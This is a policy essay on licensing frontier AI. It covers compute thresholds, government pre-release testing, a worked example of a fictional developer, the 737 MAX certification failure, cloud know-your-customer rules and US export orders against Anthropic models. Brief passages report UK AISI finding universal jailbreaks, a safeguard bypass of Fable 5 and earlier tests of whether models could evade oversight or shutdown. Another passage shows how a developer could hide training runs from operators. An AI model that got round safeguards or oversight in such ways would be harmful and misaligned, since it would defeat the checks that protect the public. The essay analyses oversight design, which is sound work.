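Governor Gavin Newsom gave a good reason to want a better threshold when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law. In Europe, the Commission can already deal with such a model by designating it, but someone must first notice the model.

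It is probably best to use both measures in turn. A developer would have to notify the authority and test its model once training passed a fairly low compute threshold, and it would need a licence to release the model only if the tests showed a dangerous ability. Most of the harmless models above the threshold would then not need a licence. The authority would also need a power like the Commission's to call in a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. A licence to train would still have to rely on compute, perhaps with tests of the developer's previous model as a guide to the next one.

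### Which companies the lines would bind

CSIS used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, to count the models above each threshold in May 2026. It found three above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

That conclusion is doubtful. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered, yet none of its models is among the three. More likely, outsiders don't have the figures. If so, the count is better evidence of how hard a compute threshold is to check from outside than of how many companies it covers.

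Anthropic's proposed threshold would almost certainly cover Anthropic. Its revenue of about $65 billion a year is 130 times the proposed minimum, and a company that accepts California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP can hardly be below 10^25. OpenAI wants rules for a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and it is plainly one of them. Google would accept 10^26 as a starting point. It has probably trained a model that large, but the CSIS count includes no Google model above that threshold, so an outsider could not use the count to show that Google's proposal would cover Google.

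Microsoft's position is harder to determine because it proposed no numerical threshold in 2023. The obvious example of a highly capable model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI would have been the first developer to need a licence. Microsoft now develops its own advanced models and screens any that fall under the European, Californian or New York laws, but its framework doesn't name a model that has met those laws' thresholds. Meta has proposed no legal threshold.

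There is therefore little sign that the leading companies proposed thresholds to exempt themselves. The more serious weakness is that other developers can fall below them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent only about $6 million on its R1 model, though the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. A Michigan bill is meant to address such cases. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. It would still miss models from developers whose total spending on computing was below that level.

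### What companies have contributed

Companies have supplied some of the knowledge that Microsoft promised, mostly by publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has issued papers on measuring training compute and a technical report on risk thresholds, which Microsoft says it draws on. Such work can give officials a common way to measure compute, but the industry has offered less evidence for where to set the threshold. Reason Foundation notes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among those who recommended 10^26. Anthropic says its thresholds reflect its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but it gives no measurements to support them.

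Microsoft's framework is more useful on capabilities. It sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous work. For biological and similar weapons, a model is medium risk if it gives an expert with a doctorate some help developing a known threat. It is high risk if it gives someone with only a general scientific education meaningful help with a known threat, or helps the expert with a new one. It is critical risk if it might make a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use. High and critical models need further review and safeguards before release.

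A government could use these definitions in a licensing law, but it would have to make them more precise. Microsoft does not say how much help is "meaningful" or which test score would show it. It prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is still developing. It has no thresholds yet for two other dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and says it is still researching how to evaluate them.

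The same document shows how far practice has moved from the 2023 pledge. In February 2026 Microsoft aligned the scope of its framework with the laws of the EU, California and New York, so those governments' compute thresholds now help determine which of its models it screens. California, in turn, relies on developers to define dangerous capabilities. Neither governments nor developers have shown how much danger corresponds to a given amount of compute.

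Companies could help fill that gap. For each recent model, they could give officials the training compute, the date, the scores on biology and hacking tests with the safeguards switched off, and the compute the model used during those tests. With such figures from several companies, officials could see at what point a dangerous ability first appeared and how quickly the compute needed for it fell. Publishing a policy with four risk levels doesn't produce this evidence, but the agreements that Microsoft and four other developers have made to let CAISI test their models before release might produce some of it.

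Companies have also helped to shape European rules more directly, through the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. The code is voluntary and explains how developers can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and critics objected that this gave them better access than civil-society groups.

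The sharpest dispute over the code was about outside testing. CSIS reports that industry thought compulsory third-party evaluations went beyond the AI Act, which lets developers evaluate their own models. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation but lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find suitable experts. Companies failed to remove the requirement, but its final scope was somewhat narrower. Finding out whether their access produced the exemptions would require comparing the successive drafts with what developers asked for in the workshops. The exemption for similar models might have been sensible anyway, since testing a near-copy of a safe model would use up scarce evaluators. The exemption for developers who can't find experts is harder to defend,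 because the developer decides how hard to look.

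## Whether a government can judge an application without relying on the applicant

Once a threshold determines who must apply for a licence, officials have to decide what an applicant must show and whether to believe it. Microsoft's second pledge was to help define those requirements. A future applicant's role in writing them matters less if officials can check for themselves whether each one is met. Otherwise, officials rely on the applicant for both the requirements and the evidence of meeting them.

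### Who holds the evidence

In 2023 Microsoft wanted developers applying for a license to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, have people inside and outside the company test the model at several checkpoints, and monitor it after release. The developer holds most of the evidence for each of these steps.

| Requirement | Who holds the evidence | How an authority could check it |
|---|---|---|
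| Notice of large training runs | The developer and, in part, the datacentre operator | Compare the notice with the operator's records |
| Risk assessment | The developer | Demand the underlying results and get a second opinion |
| Internal testing | The developer | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| External testing | The outside testers, as far as the developer gave them access | Choose the testers, or run the tests itself |
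| Checkpoints | The developer, which keeps saved copies of the partly trained model | Pick some of the copies and test them |
| Monitoring after release | The developer and the cloud operator; victims and security researchers may see the harm first | Require incident reports and take complaints from the public |

The risk assessment is the hardest to check, because officials see only what the developer put in it. If the developer left out a worrying result, officials could ask for it only if they knew the test had taken place. A developer that publishes a model's weights also has little to report from monitoring, because it can't see what people do with their copies.

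A government relies least on the applicant's word when it tests the model itself, because its officials can then produce their own evidence. In 2023, governments had little capacity to do this. Microsoft cited tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, to reassure readers of the Blueprint that people could still control the best models. Those tests had found that neither model was capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down.

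### What government testers can find out

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The three companies also agreed to early testing by UK AISI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

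Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions matter because when a model refuses to write an attack on a bank's network, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. A thorough examiner therefore needs both a version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and the public version, to measure how well the safeguards work.

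UK AISI has learned a good deal this way. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises its findings up to December 2025. The institute's staff got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Models also succeeded at about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with under 10% two years earlier. A licensing authority would want findings like these, and the institute obtained them without a developer having to vouch for them.

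In 2023 Microsoft offered governments its "specialized knowledge", but in May 2026 Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security risks depended on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. Her remark was partly a courtesy to new partners, but it is plausible. Weapons scientists and intelligence agencies know things about biological weapons and cyberattacks that a software company doesn't. For these dangers, officials are probably better placed than Microsoft to write the requirement.

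Government testers still rely on the developer in three ways. The developer decides how much access they get and for how long. It knows which tools and instructions bring out the model's full abilities. They also depend on its word that the model they tested is the one it will release. The authority could easily check this last point by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights and comparing it with the released model's. The first two problems call for a legal right of access and staff who know how to use it. It is hard to judge either from CAISI's total of 40 evaluations, because NIST did not break the total down by length, depth of access or effect on the release.

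### The June order and the framework nobody published

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was meant to make early access more regular. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Because those partners come next, the public might wait longer than 30 days.

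This is the only capability threshold in American law set by officials, but it covers only hacking and applies only to developers that volunteer. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory. The original draft called for up to 90 days of access, and companies pushed for 14, according to The Standard's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Thirty days is plenty for tests like UK AISI's search for jailbreaks, but short for a study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, which can take months.

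Keeping the tests secret helps a government that doesn't want to rely on applicants, because a developer can't train its model to pass a test it has never seen. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA chose a sensible threshold or applied it evenly to every company.

In late July, when officials were reportedly close to a final version of the framework, it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The administration finished the text by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August (CBS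 News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Five weeks later, the White House had still not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Developers have therefore probably had a chance to discuss requirements that the public has never read. Outsiders cannot compare the requirements with whatever help developers gave in shaping them.

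### How Britain lost its early access and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, which it had not done with any earlier model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had had access. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

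The policy lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the reversal the next day. He had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring it about. When Bloomberg asked him whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit).

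Britain's institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests powerful models, but its skill didn't help once developers stopped providing them. It tests by agreement, so it had no legal power to demand the models. A licensing authority could not work on those terms, because an applicant that expected a bad result could decline the test. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model there, but it would then have to be willing to do without a model whose developer refused.

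A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models before they went abroad "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, officials were deciding who could see a model, and when, in a voluntary testing system under an order that disclaims any power to require a licence. Companies have reasons to comply even so. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use its say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

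CAISI's access may therefore be more secure in practice than it looks on paper. But informal pressure follows no published standard, and companies have no way to appeal it. A statute could give CAISI a right of access even when a company is reluctant, and protect companies by listing what officials may demand.

### A compulsory test that can't stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that Congress give CAISI a right to test but not a right to refuse. In a June 2026 critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan went through OpenAI's text clause by clause and asked what each clause would need to work.

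Khan mainly objects that a "mandatory" evaluation without a veto is closer to advice. The government would in effect run a well-funded team of attackers, and the developer would have to disclose the results. Khan thinks this is workable for most harms and weakest for irreversible catastrophes. Khan also grants that the design has the legitimate purpose of keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers.

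Khan thinks OpenAI's rule that a developer may go ahead if CAISI is late makes matters worse, because the evaluation would have the least effect when the testers were busiest. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects CAISI to be shorter of staff than of computing power, because running a model costs far less than training one and CAISI would have to compete with the laboratories' salaries. Khan suggests either matching CAISI's budget to the number of models or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

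Another of Khan's points also applies to Microsoft's pledge. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, partly using figures the developers supply. Whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous, and Khan argues that a neutral law resting on "industry-authored benchmarks" is really an industry regime. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but proposes published methods, independent validation, and a rule that the public body has the final say on the text. These safeguards would suit Microsoft's help with licence requirements equally well.

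Khan also doubts that the government needs to build a network of private assessors. Such networks make sense when officials have too many assessments to handle. With about five frontier laboratories, officials could do the work themselves, probably sooner, and without the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its assessor.

### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer called Northfield has just finished a model called Heron. Northfield's own testers tried to get Heron to break into a well-defended practice network and failed. A government team with better tools would find that Heron succeeds in three attempts out of ten.

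The authority has two teams, and each evaluation takes 30 days. Five developers submit models on the same day, and Heron is last in the queue. The teams test two models by day 30 and two more by day 60, so they finish with Heron on day 90. Where the law sets a deadline, it is 45 days.

Under a licence, the authority decides whether Heron can be released, based on Northfield's file and the authority's own tests. Heron can't be released before day 90, when the authority sees the result and either refuses release or allows it only to vetted customers. If Heron had been harmless, Northfield and its customers would have waited three months for nothing. This gives everyone a reason to shorten the wait, and the easiest way is for the authority to accept Northfield's own results.

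Under test-and-block, Northfield may release the model when the deadline passes unless the authority has stopped it. The authority relies mainly on its own tests, but here it has none by day 45. Northfield releases Heron on day 46, and the public has it for more than six weeks before the authority discovers the danger and orders its withdrawal. If Northfield had published the weights, the order would achieve very little. The 30-day extension Khan suggests would run out on day 75, still too early. With both the extension and a third team, the authority would finish testing Heron on day 60, in time to stop it. An extension therefore helps only an authority with nearly enough staff. The countdown should also start only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need, or a slow developer could use up the testing time.

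Under self-certification, Northfield uses its own evidence to decide whether Heron passes. It declares on the first day that Heron passed its tests and releases it that afternoon. The queue doesn't matter, because Northfield doesn't have to wait for the government. When someone later uses Heron to attack a hospital, the authority can't punish Northfield for lying, because the declaration was honest.

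An industry body could improve on this by setting tougher tests. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let leading companies create such a body for safety and security standards under the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. But if each company still tested its own model, the evidence would still come from the applicant.

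### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation has the strict kind of licence. Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA lacks the engineers to check everything, and the law lets it delegate work to manufacturers. The system's worst recent failure began with this delegation, a shortcut that would also tempt Heron's examiners. Boeing paid and managed a unit of about 1,500 employees who could approve work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised the unit had about 45 people.

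The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. On 29 October 2018, a false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

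The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the certification documents didn't fully describe the changed version to the agency. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.

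The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further in September 2020, finding that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department worth over $2.5 billion, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

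The FAA needed more than better information. After the Lion Air crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An AI authority could likewise get an alarming result from its own testers and still hesitate to stop a valuable product.

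Another official inquiry, however, supported delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the law that December, but it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say over which employees could represent it, and introduced penalties for interfering with them. An AI law that let developers' staff or paid evaluators do part of the work would need similar rules from the start. It would also need to treat updates carefully. The MAX was legally a new version of a 1960s design, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed, and Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor change. A developer could similarly describe a new model as a small revision of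 an approved one.

The aviation case doesn't fully carry over to AI. Aircraft engineers work to a numerical target of no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they have decades of accident records to check their estimates against. An AI authority has no such target, so it would find it harder to say that an applicant's evidence falls short.

In other respects an AI regulator's job is easier. Officials can copy a model's file and test it themselves, whereas an aircraft has an enormous number of parts to certify. They would need to delegate far less, provided the law entitled them to the file and Congress paid for the staff. They would also have more reason to get the first decision right, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public the way regulators could ground every MAX within days.

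## Whether companies would help enforce the rules against themselves

A developer could avoid every test in a licensing regime by not applying for a licence. The authority therefore needs a way to find unlicensed training runs. Microsoft's third pledge was to support enforcement, and its plan depends on datacentres. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of work, and a developer can't easily hide that from whoever owns the chips.

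### What datacentre operators would have to do

In the Blueprint, Microsoft compared its plan to the rules for telecommunications networks. Datacentre operators would need a licence, check some customers and perhaps report computing use that looks like a large training run. Microsoft left open which company should collect and keep the customers' details. The plan has four further parts:

- Developers must "know the cloud", which means using only licensed datacentres for highly capable models.
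- Operators exchange information about threats with the developer and a regulator.
- Operators could help enforce export controls, including those on chips and models.
- Operators must be able to intervene if people are losing control of an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

Microsoft proposed the power to intervene only for AI systems that control things like power supplies, as a backup to the "safety brakes" built into those systems. An operator would report an unlicensed training run, but Microsoft did not propose that the operator should halt it, so training could continue until the regulator ordered someone to stop it.

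The Blueprint is also inconsistent about whether the third pledge covers training. The detailed statement of the pledge refers to datacentres used for the "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, while the surrounding text and a diagram include their development. A law would have to cover training explicitly, or it would miss the training runs that operators are supposed to report.

### How an operator would notice an unlicensed run

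*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for giving this job to cloud companies, which supply computing power. They could protect models, keep records, check what customers do and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Without this help, regulators depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves. Few companies can host a frontier model, so the regulator would have a manageable number to supervise.

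Suppose Northfield, the imaginary developer of Heron, rents 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a new model without a licence. At the chip speeds used earlier to explain compute thresholds, the run takes about 3.1×10^25 operations. The operator can see that one customer is running 10,000 connected chips day and night. At $2 per chip per hour, the operator also bills Northfield about $43 million.

Heim and colleagues think operators could probably use such data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computation it has used, without reading the customer's code. Operators already collect much of this data. In this example, the operator asks Northfield for its licence, gets no satisfactory answer, and reports the run. Heim and colleagues suggest a stronger response than Microsoft proposed: operators could refuse computing power to a developer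 without a licence.

An operator could check little about a licensed developer. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell what material a model is learning from or whether the developer has run a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their secrets, but it needs more research. For now, datacentre records are much more useful for finding unlicensed runs than for checking whether licence holders keep to their conditions.

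### How Northfield could avoid detection

Northfield could divide the work among several operators. If the law required reports of runs above 10^25 operations, four equal parts of about 7.8×10^24 would each fall below the threshold. Northfield could use the operators one after another, training for about three weeks with each and then copying the unfinished model to the next. Training one model in four places at once would be hard because large training runs needed chips in the same location, as Heim and colleagues noted in 2024.

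A regulator could catch this by setting a lower threshold for reports and adding up each customer's use across all operators. That works only if the operators know who the customer really is, and Northfield might open each account through a different subsidiary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) recognised that identity checks would not prevent every malicious use of cloud services. In separate comments on chip controls, it warned that Chinese customers might disguise their location or identity.

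Northfield could also try to make training look like ordinary use. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from those that earn a reward, so much of the work is generating text, as it is when a finished model serves the public. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that operators would need better ways to classify work when customers try to evade detection.

If Northfield bought its own chips, there would be no separate operator to report it. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, as Microsoft's datacentre licences would. But Northfield would have to report its own run, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as chip sales records, electricity use or site visits.

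Finally, Northfield could train abroad with an operator that doesn't have to report to American officials. Heim and colleagues think their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They did not work out the international law in detail and described their paper as a conceptual model, not a policy ready for governments to use.

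### Policing customers, rivals and itself

A cloud company loses money if it turns away a customer. In the example, an honest report could cost the operator $43 million and give its other customers a reason to look for a less watchful supplier. The operator therefore has an incentive to interpret "looks like a large training run" as narrowly as the law allows.

A cloud provider may have the opposite incentive if its customer is also a competitor. To check a rival developer that rented its chips, Microsoft would have to examine the size and timing of the rival's training runs, which is valuable commercial information. A false alarm could also delay the rival's model by weeks. Banks also report suspicious customers, but they rarely compete with them.

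The conflict is greatest for Microsoft's own models, which it would have to report itself. Its checks on OpenAI, its close partner, would not have been fully independent in 2023 either.

Heim and colleagues acknowledged that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to operators of large AI datacentres and to customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single workload. That is reassuring for most cloud customers but less so for frontier developers, because the few companies affected compete with each other.

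A law could reduce the conflict by requiring operators to report all computing use above a fixed amount, which would leave them less room for judgement about individual customers. It could also forbid the staff who handle these reports to share them with the company's model developers. For an operator's own models, it could require the operator to give the meter readings and billing records to an outside auditor. Microsoft's pledge includes none of these safeguards, although the company called its plan a set of early ideas that needed more work.

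### The customer checks that Commerce proposed

The US government soon proposed a version of two of Microsoft's mechanisms, customer checks and reports of large training runs. They appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule would have applied to American companies that rent out computing power, and only to their foreign customers. Its main requirements were:

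- Cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.
- They would certify their checking procedures every year and give officials a copy within ten days of a request.
- They would report any transaction they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.
- Commerce could bar or restrict accounts linked to foreign attackers, or to countries where many of them obtained American cloud services. Each such order would last up to a year unless Commerce extended it.

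A company could avoid the identity checks if Commerce approved its programme for detecting and preventing abuse. In deciding, officials would consider whether the company had joined an industry group on the subject and whether it cooperated voluntarily with investigators. This part of the rule would have rewarded the kind of help Microsoft promised.

The identity checks would have been a real change. According to comments the department received in an earlier consultation, cloud companies normally asked new customers for an email address and a way to pay, but had no uniform set of details to collect. But the rule would have left a large gap in enforcing AI licences, because its records and checks would not have covered American developers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to American customers whose computing use reached frontier levels.

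### What Microsoft and the other companies said

Commerce received 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters urged it to drop the disclosure duties, and others urged it to apply the rule to fewer products and companies. Several warned that honest AI developers might move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the identity checks.

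In its filing of 29 April, Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Amazon Web Services, another very large cloud company, raised security concerns about the proposals, and BSA, a software trade association, wanted a narrower rule that would cost cloud companies less.

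Two other trade associations went further. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, doubted that the identity checks would achieve the government's aims and said the rule might exceed the powers Congress had granted. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, expected the rule to undermine privacy, international data transfers and even its own national security goals. The US-China Business Council objected to the reports on AI training because a cloud company would have to know whether a transaction could lead to a large model with dangerous abilities, which it thought the industry couldn't feasibly do.

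Microsoft had seemed more supportive of customer checks in an earlier consultation on whether the government should stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through the cloud. It opposed a countrywide ban and wanted restrictions on named organisations. It also suggested that Commerce impose know-your-customer duties on cloud companies instead of export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). Less than three months after that report, Microsoft asked Commerce to cut back its draft customer checks.

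These positions are compatible, since a company can want customer checks but think that a particular draft collects too much of the wrong data. In July 2023 Microsoft had promised to support "the development of" an expanded know-your-customer idea, and commenting on a draft is one way to do that. But the sequence would also make sense if Microsoft favoured the checks mainly while they were an alternative to something more burdensome.

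Groups outside the industry shared some of the companies' doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw drawbacks in using identity checks to deter abuse and thought the exemption for companies with good abuse-prevention programmes had potential. It wanted Commerce to set minimum standards for those programmes and to give companies a fair process before withdrawing an exemption. CSET advised the department to go ahead with only the identity checks for now, and to explain the purpose of monitoring AI training more clearly. Since independent experts also found faults in the draft, Microsoft's criticism is weak evidence that it was trying to escape enforcement. However, CSET considered the identity checks an important first step, while CCIA doubted that they would work at all.

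In September 2024 Commerce proposed a separate rule for AI developers. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, and on their security measures and safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report the clusters too. Even with both rules in force, officials would not have received cloud companies' reports on American customers' training runs to compare with the developers' own reports.

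Akin expected Commerce to complete the rule on customer checks, but neither rule was final when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That order had told the department to require the reports on training, so the change of president did more to end those reports than the companies' comments did. The identity checks did not lose their legal basis in the same way, because they also rested on an order from January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term.

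### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, without a licensing law, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic had launched both earlier that week. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted.

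An American official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, the main rules on exporting sensitive civilian technology (Dasgupta, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, 2026). This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

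Anthropic complied and went further than the order's wording required, switching off both models for every customer, including Americans, instead of trying to separate users by nationality. Better customer checks might have allowed a narrower response, but it would still have been complicated. Many companies build a model into their own software, so Anthropic may know which company is paying without knowing which of its employees are using the model. Someone would have had to check the nationality of each of those employees to apply the order precisely.

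Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. It understood that officials had learned people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws in it. The company said this had revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before the launch, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

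Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and the government did not publish its own. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the order prevented serious harm or withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people for very little benefit.

According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the warning to the government had come from an Amazon researcher through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon supplies Anthropic with cloud computing and also develops its own models. A cloud company had therefore reported a customer that was also a competitor, which could also happen under Microsoft's plan. Amazon may have acted purely out of concern for security, but if a supplier's tip can stop a rival's product within days, the authority needs to check the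 tip independently and let the rival respond.

Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The department soon lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access by 1 July, still without an official explanation (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). For almost three weeks, the United States had required a licence for foreign access to a frontier model, but not for training or release in general.

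The legal basis is uncertain. Export rules usually concern goods, software or technical information that crosses a border, but the weights of these models stayed in the United States while people abroad used the models online. Reddie argues that officials and companies still lack a clear answer on what counts as an export in such a case. In the future, a company might fight a similar order in court.

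The episode is good evidence that a frontier developer will quickly obey a direct government order, even one it thinks mistaken. It is weaker evidence of whether developers would help voluntarily, because Anthropic would have broken the law by refusing. In its statement, Anthropic still supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a process that was set out in law, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

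### The European Commission's powers

European law is more specific about what a developer must hand over. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If testing raises serious concerns about a risk across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

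Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies if a company refuses access for an evaluation or gives the Commission misleading information. Developers don't need the Commission's consent before release, so these powers are closer to the test-and-block design than to a licence.

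The Act does not require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs. Developers must notify the Commission themselves, within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that they will meet it. If a developer failed to do so, the Commission would have to find out some other way, and its evaluation unit is too small to examine many companies closely. Reports from datacentre operators, like those Microsoft proposed, would therefore be useful in Europe too.

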